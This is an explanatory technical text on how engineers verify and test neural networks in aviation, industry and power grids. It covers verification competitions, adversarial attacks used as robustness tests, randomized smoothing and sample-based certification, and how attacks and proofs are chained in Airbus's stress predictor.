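Engineers trained the 45 ACAS Xu networks to replace a large table of turn advisories for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and returns five scores, one per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One typical property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

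Katz, Barrett and colleagues used ten such properties when they introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition's version applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. In 2026, three tools settled all of them and found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in the published list in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, not counting start-up time.

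Verification is now fast enough here, but someone still has to judge the 47 failures. Each counterexample is a concrete encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can simulate it and see whether the advisory would do any harm. That judgement depends on knowing why the requirement exists. The 2026 competition also included 50 checks of whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and each of four tools showed that all 50 failed. The organisers had not yet received a description of these checks when they published the results, so readers cannot tell whether the networks are faulty or the requirement was unreasonable.

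Collins Aerospace applied formal verification to a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarises the results, which he obtained with Liu and Osipychev using the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also revealed an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away when an oncoming intruder is at the minimum distance. I think the second result is more useful because it gave the engineers a specific fault to fix.

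### Remaining life of aircraft bearings

Collins Aerospace's real bearing estimator is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along its window of sensor data. Its estimates help ground staff plan maintenance. The company and EASA used the estimator in ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project that published its report in April 2023. The team assessed data quality with statistical methods, then used formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. Cofer uses "robustness" more narrowly than usual, to mean the response to inputs near the edge of the ODD.

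To make the existing tools practical, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) replaces each property over the whole input space with a set of local properties, one around each point of the test data. This makes monotonicity much easier to check. The output at the test point is a known number, so the check becomes an ordinary output bound on whether the estimate ever exceeds that number when a reading gets worse from that point. The paper then combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

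Proving the local properties does not prove the global one, and Kirov and colleagues leave bounding the resulting error to future work. How much this error matters depends on where a fault lies. In the small bearing network, 50 random test readings would have a better than 99% chance of including one in the faulty triangle, because training data are common there, but they would almost certainly miss a fault that affected only cold bearings that shake hard.

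EASA's summary of ForMuLA names scalability as the main unsolved problem, especially for models with many inputs, but tools can now handle this particular application. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) released trained models, test data and a procedure for generating properties. In 2026, seven tools settled all the competition's questions about these networks, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

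The questions are still modest, and all are local except those about the estimate's expected range. The stability questions cover disturbances of 5 to 40% in 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs, with the rest, at least 96%, taken as exact. A loose mounting or an electrical fault could easily disturb more than that. However, a refutation under a 40% disturbance does not necessarily reveal a fault in the network if the real sensors are never that far off.

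### Braking distance, cooling towers and power grids

*Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, develops a way to measure how often a network violates a property. The case study is a surrogate network, which replaces another calculation, in this case to estimate an aircraft's braking distance. Physics suggests that the estimate should be monotonic in some inputs. For example, a brake in worse condition should never shorten it. Vidot's algorithm divides the input space into parts and uses a mixed-integer solver to compute lower and upper bounds on the volume where monotonicity fails.

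The bearing network shows how two such bounds can arise. Dividing the ODD into 100 squares with sides of 0.1 lets a solver determine whether the estimate rises with vibration in all, part or none of each square. It rises throughout 5 squares and in part of each of 7 more, so the failure covers between 5% and 12% of the ODD. The exact figure is 8.3%, and smaller squares would bring the bounds closer to it. The list of squares is as useful as the percentage, because engineers can retrain the network on readings from those squares or stop the system from using the network there.

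At CERN, the cooling-tower network imitates a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Researchers have also begun formal checks on a network for radiation monitors and are studying the robustness of another that helps to align parts of the Large Hadron Collider. Fink and colleagues compare the available methods and find that none covers every use. Searching for counterexamples scales best but cannot prove that a property holds. Model checking, which explores the possible states of a whole program, can express the richest properties and can also find bugs in the code that runs on the final device. In their experience, however, it is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs. They add that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in safety functions.

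Power grids offer a larger case. Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict good settings for a grid from the demand for power. The settings must obey physical and operating limits:

- The power flowing into and out of each node must balance.
- No line may carry more than its limit.
- Generators must stay within their output ranges.
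- Voltages must stay within their allowed ranges.

The researchers added the equations for these limits to the network as extra layers, so the combined network outputs the size of any violation. The property is then a simple output bound that requires the worst violation to stay below a tolerance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 questions and refuted 6, while PyRAT settled only 40. The researchers had chosen the disturbances and tolerances so that a simple attack would find no violation, so all six refutations are failures that this attack missed.

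Even a strong tool such as α,β-CROWN can return a proof that other tools contradict. In a new set of 50 questions on adaptive cruise control, it proved 34 and refuted 16, but PyRAT and Vibecheck each returned 17 counterexamples, so at least one question has both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, so this was probably one of the borderline cases covered by their tolerance rule.

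### Requirements for networks that read images

In all these cases, a few ranges are enough to describe X. For a runway detector, X should be the set of all images that show a runway, and nobody can write a formula that separates these from all other images. Cofer observes that neural networks are strongest at perception, but that perception networks are also the hardest to verify, because they are large and their requirements are difficult to state. Researchers have found several substitutes for such a formula, and each adds an assumption to the proof.

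One substitute is to start from a single labelled image and calculate how it would change if the camera moved. For indoor robots, the competition uses a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns slightly. The tool is given the lowest and highest value of each pixel and has to prove that the label stays the same for any combination of values within these ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. The combinations include every image from the real movement, so a proof covers that movement. They also include many images that no camera could take, because neighbouring pixels do not vary independently, so a counterexample may be one of these. The method assumes that the map is accurate and the original label is correct, and it covers only one kind of movement at a time.

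A generative model allows verification over much larger sets of inputs. Engineers train a second network to generate an image of the scene from a few numbers, and connect its output to the network they want to verify. For a controller that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway, the inputs are the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, a tool can cover whole ranges of positions and headings. The property in the competition requires the steering command to stay within a margin of a simple linear reference formula throughout each region of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 59 of 60 cases and refuted it in the other.

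These proofs apply to the images that the generator can draw. They carry over to the real aircraft only if the generator can reproduce everything the camera might see, and I doubt that two numbers can represent every change in light, weather and tarmac. A refutation can be just as hard to interpret. In another set, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The two distances should roughly agree, but α,β-CROWN refuted this for 12 of the 21 questions and proved it for only 8. The error could lie in the estimate or in the drawing.

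Engineers can also state the requirement for the vehicle instead of the image, for example that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway or never comes too close to another. This is a property of the closed loop, in which each output affects the next input. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) note that researchers usually verify these networks in isolation, and propose verifying them together with the aircraft's motion. Verification in isolation may miss a collision caused by a series of individually reasonable advisories, or flag a bad advisory that is harmless because the next one corrects it.

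The direct method calculates all the states the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. It usually gives a guarantee only for a limited number of steps, and the bounds tend to widen along the way. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the latest round of a yearly competition for closed-loop tools. To get a guarantee without a time limit, engineers can look for a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state x and meets two conditions:

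- If B(x) ≥ 0, then x is safe.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x⁺) ≥ 0, where x⁺ is the state one step later.

A vehicle that starts with B ≥ 0 then stays safe forever, although the tool needs to check only one step. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such properties, for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted the other six.

The guarantee depends on the model that predicts x⁺. In a related set of 80 stability properties for a quadrotor drone, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the properties, but only for the approximate dynamics. To extend the proofs to the real drone, an engineer would have to bound the approximation error. A vehicle that steers by camera also needs a model of what the camera sees, so a closed-loop proof still requires a generator or something similar.

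### A proof is only as good as its specification

A network that outputs "700 hours" for every reading would be useless, but it would pass the noise requirement, the vibration requirement and any sensible output bound. Sceptics can fairly say that a proof guarantees only the requirements someone wrote down, which for learned components are often a small part of what matters. Cofer lists the completeness of requirements among the open problems of assurance for the same reason.

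Nobody proposes to rely on such proofs alone. An accuracy test would immediately expose a network with constant output, and a proof can catch small reversals that the test overlooks. Tests also depend on a specification, since someone has to decide which outputs count as correct. Attempting a proof can also improve the specification. When a tool returns a counterexample, the engineers have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong. The workflow described by Fink and colleagues includes a return to earlier steps for this purpose.

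The objection still holds for failures that nobody has imagined. Of the three kinds of property, only agreement with a reference over the whole ODD comes close to excluding them, and it requires a reference that already gives the right answers. Cofer thinks engineers may be able to show the absence of unintended behaviour for networks like ACAS Xu, which replace a conventional method. A camera-based landing system has no such reference. Even where one exists, a network that agrees with it perfectly will repeat its mistakes, such as a wrong turn recommended by the table.

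## How robustness is measured: perturbations, attacks and statistics

To measure robustness, engineers need only a set of labelled inputs that they can disturb, such as a few thousand photographs of runways.

The meaning of a robustness measurement depends on the disturbance used. With bounded noise, each input value can shift independently by up to a fixed limit. This is easy to define and suits verification tools, so Longuet and Elouazzani (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, used it to check small networks that detect faults in satellites' reaction wheels. However, few physical processes produce exactly this noise. Natural corruptions such as fog, motion blur or sensor drift are closer to real operating conditions but harder to define mathematically. In a deliberate attack, someone who knows the network chooses the disturbance that does the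 most harm.

Sensor drift illustrates why the choice of perturbation matters. Averaging 100 vibration readings from a bearing removes about nine tenths of the random noise, because the noise differs from one reading to the next, but it doesn't reduce drift, which adds the same error to every reading.

Mixing several corruptions makes a result harder to use. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a test of a network that classifies surface defects on industrial parts. Each image had separate 70% chances of blur, a brightness change and random noise. At the mildest of three strengths, where brightness changed by at most 12%, accuracy fell to 87.78%. About a third of the images received all three disturbances and about 3% received none, so an engineer cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether to fix the lighting or the camera mount. The paper presents this as a stress test, not as evidence of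 robustness in a factory, which seems right.

### Average and worst-case figures

Four quantities appear in most robustness reports:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the network gets right. For a numerical estimate, "right" means within a stated tolerance.
- **Accuracy under a perturbation** is the same share after engineers disturb each input at a stated strength.
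- **Worst-case accuracy** is the share of inputs that the network gets right under every perturbation in a stated set.
- **The smallest breaking perturbation** of an input is the least disturbance that violates the requirement there.

For the bearing network at v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, that disturbance is about 0.056 on each reading. If the noise can reach 0.06 and every value up to that limit is equally likely, the estimate moves by more than 0.5 only when both readings shift almost fully in the same direction, which happens in one random draw out of 180. This pair of readings therefore passes 99.4% of the time under random noise but counts as a failure in a worst-case score.

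The gap between the effects of random noise and a worst-case disturbance grows with the number of inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of d equally weighted inputs, and independent, uniformly distributed noise shifts each input by up to ε. In the worst case all d shifts push the output the same way, whereas random shifts mostly cancel. The worst-case change is √(3d) times the standard deviation of the random change. This factor is 2.4 for two inputs and 96 for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, so a network can look almost immune to random noise and still fail badly against a chosen disturbance of the same size.

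### Searching for the worst case

An attack finds such a disturbance by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. Near v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, the bearing estimate is y = 13 − 5v − 4t, so the gradient is (−5, −4) and y falls fastest when both readings rise. Raising each reading by the full noise of 0.06 gives v = 0.66 and t = 0.46, where y = 7.86. This differs from the undisturbed estimate of 8.4 by 0.54, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the attack has found a counterexample after a single calculation.

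In general the step is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, which is −y here and usually the training error for a classifier. Software computes the gradient ∇L almost as it does in training, but with respect to the inputs instead of the weights.

One step is enough for the bearing network because its formula is linear across the whole noise square. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. After each step, it moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

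An attack may find no violation only because its search was poor. At v = 0.2 and t = 0.5, both ReLU units of the bearing network are inactive, y is 10 and the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack from this point never moves, whatever the noise limit. But if noise can reach 0.1, the readings v = 0.3 and t = 0.6 give y = 9.4, which violates the requirement. Starting from a random point in the noise square helps, because the first unit is active in a quarter of the square and following the gradient there leads to the corner that violates the requirement. With ten random starts, there is still about a 6% chance that all of them land where the gradient is zero.

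Some defences flatten the gradient in much the same way without removing the counterexamples, an effect that researchers call gradient masking. To make results comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients at all. Even this standard set has missed counterexamples:

- A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Researchers then replaced one awkward step in its gradient calculation with an approximation, and the score fell to 73.10%.
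- For a defence built on an existing network, attackers computed disturbances on the original network and applied them to the defended one. Its score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.
- A third model had already scored only 18.50%. Square Attack with 30 restarts, together with a gradient attack, cut that to 7.40%.

Tools now test for masking directly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that detected it in 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

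The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound, because those inputs are safe from every attack in the set. For the only leaderboard entry with both figures, 32.64% of images withstood the attacks and 32.24% had a proof, so its worst-case accuracy lies between those values. The trade-off was a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

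### How far robustness lags behind clean accuracy

Most of these measurements use standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps on the CIFAR sets and by at most 4 on ImageNet. The table lists the top models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, and the most robust ImageNet model in a July 2026 comparison.

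| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best defended | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Almost all defended models get their robustness from adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the disturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the source of the ImageNet row, measured how much clean accuracy models lose through this training by comparing 186 defended models with similar undefended ones. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four combinations of dataset and attack limit. For about half the models, the reference had to be a related architecture rather than an exact match. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

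The average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what researchers could achieve now.

Making a network larger does not by itself protect it from attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, ranging from 21 million to 300 million parameters. The task was to retrieve matching photographs. With no defence, changes of 3 brightness steps out of 255 reduced the retrieval score to below 1.6% for all three sizes.

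How much of this matters to a factory is debatable. Bunzel suggests that losing two points may be acceptable in return for protection against attacks, whereas losing ten might make a model unusable. A firm whose cameras are inside a locked production cell may reasonably reject either loss. It still needs to measure how vibration and bad lighting affect the network, and scores under attack are a poor substitute for that measurement.

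### Metamorphic testing

Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which are unavailable for many disturbed inputs. In a metamorphic test, engineers instead transform an input in a known way and check whether the new output relates to the original output as it should. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, ur Rehman and Izurieta explain that this suits complex systems for which no reliable answer is available.

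The vibration requirement on the bearing network is such a relation. A test that raises v from 0.2 to 0.4 at t = 0 shows that the network wrongly predicts a longer life, and it doesn't require knowing the bearing's actual life.

*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) describes AIMOS, a tool CEA-List built for this kind of testing. The user supplies a property and a transformation of the inputs, and AIMOS derives the property that should hold after the transformation. For example, if the transformation mirrors an encounter between two aircraft, a left turn should become a right turn. AIMOS then runs the model on the original and transformed inputs and counts how often the answers satisfy the derived property.

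On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the match rate varied by advisory, from 89.7% for "clear of conflict" to 95.3% for a strong left turn and 99.8% for a strong right turn. The results by network, given in CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, are more useful for finding the fault. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable, but the other three were only 60 to 70% stable. The system switches between networks during an encounter, so it may be using one of those three even when average stability across the networks is high.

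Renault supplied the other test case, in which networks assess rear-axle welds from photographs. AIMOS blurred the images step by step and ranked the candidate networks by how stable their outputs remained. According to CEA-List, Renault planned to build AIMOS into its quality control.

A network can pass a metamorphic test by giving the same wrong answer twice, for example by missing a crack in both a sharp photograph and its blurred copy. Engineers should therefore read metamorphic results alongside the network's accuracy on clean images.

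### The Confiance.ai framework and its use on welds

Both industrial cases came from the Confiance.ai programme, which turned such tests into a written procedure. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, set out the version that uses sampling and perturbation. It presupposes a requirement in a particular form, a maximum tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. The engineer then works through these steps:

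1. Collect the facts that determine the test, such as the task, the type of data and the type of perturbation.
2. Choose a tool that fits them.
3. Apply the perturbation to the test data and measure performance.
4. Compare the result with performance on the undisturbed data.
5. If the difference is within the limit, report that the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, lower the strength until the model passes. If it is far too large, stop and report the failure.

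Lowering the perturbation strength until the model passes shows how strong a perturbation it can tolerate, but the model still fails the original requirement. Someone has to improve the model or accept narrower operating limits, and readers would not learn this from a report that gave only the final passing strength.

The programme provides several tools for the third step. AIMOS links each image corruption to a physical cause, for example Gaussian noise to electrical interference, blur to camera vibration and missing pixel columns to a failing sensor. Another component runs PGD and other gradient attacks, and a third adds noise at chosen frequencies to time series. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* announced the release of open-source components in nine groups, one of which is robustness. Awadid and Robert name weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial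 inspection as applications, but the firms keep the results confidential.

*ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, last updated in July 2025, sets out the rules of a public competition on Renault's welds and gives robustness a quarter of the total score. The organisers perturb the test images with blur, brightness changes, rotation and translation, each at increasing strengths. For each kind of perturbation, they plot performance against strength and take the area under the curve. Blur and brightness each count for 30% of the robustness score, and rotation and translation for 20% each.

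The area under a performance curve is convenient for ranking networks but doesn't show the curve's shape. A network whose performance falls steadily from 1.0 on sharp images to 0.6 at the strongest blur has an area of 0.8, the same as a network that stays at 0.8 throughout. The better choice for a factory depends on how often heavy blur occurs on its line, but the area weights all blur strengths equally.

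The robustness score also depends on the performance measure. The organisers first used precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, which ignores the positive cases the network misses. In June 2025 they switched to the F1 score, which counts missed cases and false alarms equally. This is better, but still far from the factory's priorities. In the competition's cost table, passing a defective weld costs 3,000 and rejecting a good one costs 30, but the robustness score does not use these costs.

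The protocol rotates images by up to 30 degrees either way, but *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the competition's description, puts the boundary of the ODD at 10 degrees and requires the answer "unknown" beyond it. By that definition, two thirds of the tested range lies outside the ODD, and a network might lose robustness points for correctly declining to answer. The organisers set the limits for blur and brightness by eye, at the point where a person can no longer see the weld.

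*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) notes that the risk-management framework of the US standards body NIST and the standard ISO/IEC 23894 call for robustness evaluation but do not prescribe metrics or test scenarios. It proposes a short protocol for industrial time series to fill this gap.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose a network passes every test in a random sample. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. With no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about:

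p ≤ 3 / n

Ten thousand clean tests support a claim of at most 3 failures in 10,000, and nothing stronger at that level of confidence.

Only 500 of the 22,851 weld images in the competition show a defect. A network that caught all 500 without having seen them before could still miss up to 0.6% of defects. The larger dataset in the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* has roughly 114,000 images, of which 1.4%, or about 1,600, show defects. The same result on those would lower the bound to 0.19%. No sample can prove that the system meets the stated requirement of never passing a defective weld. Engineers also cannot enlarge the sample by making 100 blurred copies of each defect, because the copies are not independent of one another.

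The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. The bearing network failed in one out of 180 draws when the errors in vibration and temperature were independent. If a faulty power supply shifts both readings by the same amount, still limited to 0.06, the failure rate rises to 7.4%, or about one in 14. A valid bound computed from independent errors would not cover this fault.

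### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a worst-case guarantee if engineers change the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard result. The method builds a new classifier, g, from the original classifier, f. To classify an input, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value in each copy, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

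If f returns class A with probability p on the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g returns A for every input within a distance R of the original, where:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is Euclidean. Moving the centre of the noise by a distance r can lower the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The argument does not depend on the internal structure of f, so it holds for networks of any size.

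Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers estimate a lower bound by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 10,000 noisy copies as A, the rule above gives p ≥ 0.9997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is 0.25 × 3.43, or 0.86. If it labeled all of 100,000 copies as A, R would rise only to 1.00.

An attacker who spreads a distance of 0.86 over all the pixels changes each one only slightly. The attacker can change every value by about 4 brightness steps out of 255 in an image with 3,072 values, and by about half a step in an image with 150,000.

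The guarantee holds for g, so the product has to run g too, which takes many evaluations for each image. That can be too slow for a landing aircraft. The certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong because of a lucky sample. Engineers can reduce that chance by using more copies or certifying a smaller radius. Like any stability result, the certificate applies to whatever answer the classifier gives, even a wrong one.

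### A proposal to certify black boxes by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making sampling the basis of regulatory approval. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and specify the disturbances it covers. The developer would then have to show, from samples alone, that the failure rate stays below that limit. Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require safety without setting such a limit, and that engineers cannot derive one because society must decide how much risk to accept.

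They reject formal verification as the main method because it is NP-complete, which in their view makes it intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and because it needs the network's weights, which commercial suppliers keep secret.

Their alternative uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA randomly disturbs one input many times and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class each time. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and calculates the probability of failure from the fitted curve. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one class, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can lie from the true one. In an earlier comparison on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

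The claim about size is out of date, since α,β-CROWN has settled questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those questions covered only small changes to single images, though, so Levy and Perl are right that nobody can verify a large camera network over its whole ODD. Secret weights are an obstacle for a regulator or a firm that buys its networks from a supplier, but not for a firm that trains its own.

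A harder problem for the proposal is the size of the numbers. Levy and Perl take their example threshold from aviation, one failure in a billion operating hours, and apply it to an emergency braking system that has to detect pedestrians. To reach a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years. The simpler rule for a sample without failures requires 4.6 billion independent tests at the same confidence. A computer could run these in just over an hour at that speed, but no firm has 4.6 billion independent labelled pictures of pedestrians. Both calculations treat the threshold as a rate per image. A camera that takes one image per second produces 3,600 an hour, so applying the threshold per hour would be stricter still. The braking example contains no measurements,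 and Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept.

RoMA tries to use fewer samples by extrapolating from a normal curve, so its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits. In the simple case of the bearing network, where the true failure rate is known, a normal curve with the correct standard deviation overestimates it. For noise of up to 0.06 at v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, the curve predicts a failure in 2.4% of draws, but the true figure is 0.56%. The curve would underestimate the failure rate if a network behaved smoothly almost everywhere but failed in a region that random noise hits once in a million draws. A sample of 10,000 would miss that region 99% of the time, and its scores could still look normally distributed. Agreement to within 1% on ACAS Xu does not show that the method is accurate enough, since an error of one percentage point is ten million times the threshold.

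Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system, that Hoeffding's bound may reject systems that are safe enough, and that the certificate covers neither attacks nor out-of-distribution inputs. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise says that statistical methods in general give no absolute guarantee and can miss rare events.

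Sampling works much better when the target failure rate is less strict. To support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. This requires neither access to the model's weights nor the assumption of a normal distribution.

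## Industrial cases that chain robustness tests and proofs

An attack can only refute stability at a test point, linear bounds can only prove it, and a complete solver can do both but may need far more time. Engineers who want a verdict on every test point can run all three in sequence:

1. Attack every point and set aside those where the attack finds a counterexample.
2. Try a fast, incomplete proof on the remaining points and set aside those it proves stable.
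3. Run the complete solver on whatever is left.

The earlier bearing network examples illustrate each step. An attack disproved stability at one noise limit, linear bounds proved it at a slightly lower limit, and the reading v = t = 0.5 required a complete method.

If every tool is sound and the solver has enough time, the order of the steps affects only how long the work takes, not the verdicts.

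### Airbus's stress predictor

Planners of structural maintenance often assume that a fleet's aircraft have similar flight histories and prepare for the worst case. Calculating the stress on each aircraft's parts from its own flights would allow tailored maintenance, but conventional simulation needs too much computation for routine use. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tested Airbus networks that replace the simulation. Each network predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads, with two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing at the time.

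Airbus used to check stability by testing random disturbances around a point. With 216 inputs, this covers very little, since testing even just the highest and lowest value of each load would take 2²¹⁶ (about 10⁶⁵) runs.

The stability requirement, based on advice from structural experts, is that each predicted stress must stay within 5% of its original value when every load varies by up to 5% of its own value. If the original stress is between −10 and 10 on the network's normalised scale, it may instead change by up to 1. A test point fails if any of the 81 stresses changes by more than the permitted amount.

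The team checked 1,000 test points using projected gradient descent for the attack, CROWN for the linear bounds and a mixed-integer solver with a limit of 300 seconds per point. The table compares a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) with one trained for 500. Each triple gives the number of points proved stable, refuted and left undecided.

| Method | 2 epochs | Time | 500 epochs | Time |
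|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0 / 442 / 558 | 10.7 s | 0 / 448 / 552 | 11.5 s |
| Linear bounds only | 554 / 0 / 446 | 3.3 s | 529 / 0 / 471 | 3.4 s |
| Complete solver only | 558 / 442 / 0 | 267 s | 552 / 448 / 0 | 1,091 s |
| Attack, then solver | 558 / 442 / 0 | 19.8 s | 552 / 448 / 0 | 580 s |
| Bounds, then solver | 558 / 442 / 0 | 267 s | 552 / 448 / 0 | 827 s |
| All three | 558 / 442 / 0 | 16.6 s | 552 / 448 / 0 | 320 s |

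The full chain was 16 times as fast as the solver alone on the first network and 3.4 times as fast on the second. The gain was smaller on the second because 23 difficult points took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. The attack took about a hundredth of a second per point. Longer training made stability harder to prove without making the network more stable, since linear bounds left 23 stable points undecided instead of 4.

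The attack found every unstable point, but the engineers know this only because the solver proved the others stable. Attacks and proofs do not typically settle every point. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) notes that even small networks can have points where projected gradient descent finds no counterexample and the best verifier finds no proof. Attacks then give only an upper bound on the share of stable points, and proofs only a lower bound. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, warn that the gap between the two is often substantial.

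The requirement itself may partly explain the 44% failure rate. Suppose a stress of 12 is the difference between two load effects, 30 and 18. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 31.5 − 17.1 = 14.4, an increase of 20%. Even an exact formula for the physics would fail the requirement. The tolerance also drops abruptly from 1 to 0.5 when a predicted stress passes 10, and most of the counterexamples involved stresses beyond 10. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits deserve study.

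They also planned to make the networks more stable. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports that about 40% of the outputs caused the problems, and describes two remedies. One adds disturbed copies of the training data. The other, certified training, calculates linear bounds during training and penalises the network when the bounds exceed the permitted range. Certified training lowered the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10% on separate networks for five of the problematic outputs.

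Airbus released the chain as an open-source tool called Airobas. In July, ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, presented it in a wider set of verification tools that also includes decomon, the Airbus library that calculates the linear bounds (ANITI, 2026).

### Whether to attack or prove first

The quickest order starts with the step that settles the most points per second. On the 2-epoch network, the attack refuted 41 points per second and the linear bounds proved 168. Starting with the bounds would have saved about 5 of the 16.6 seconds, if the attack takes equally long on every point. The order matters far less than running both steps before the complete solver. When the team left out the attack, the solver took 264 seconds on 446 points, nearly all of them unstable, although the attack could find all the counterexamples in under 11 seconds.

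Whether to attack or prove first depends on the network's stage of development as well as on speed. During development it usually makes sense to attack first, because counterexamples help engineers improve the network and a proof no longer applies once they retrain it. For a finished network that should pass almost everywhere, a fast proof can settle most points, so attacking them first would waste effort.

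Khedher and colleagues at IRT SystemX and CEA recommend a pipeline in which the attack has a different purpose. Engineers first attempt a formal proof. If the network is too complex or has too many inputs for a proof, they attack it instead, and if the attack succeeds, they retrain the network or defend it in another way. A network that survives the attack has no guarantee, since the attack has replaced the proof. The same paper advises starting with attacks when proofs require a lot of computation, because it is too early to verify a network that an attack can already break. So the proof-first order best suits networks that take little computation to verify.

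The defences listed for the last stage of this pipeline include gradient masking. A network repaired this way could pass the next round of attacks even though its counterexamples remain, so engineers should follow any repair with a proof or, if that isn't possible, with attacks that do not use gradients. Khedher and colleagues left industrial trials to future work and judged that the available methods for time series were not advanced enough.

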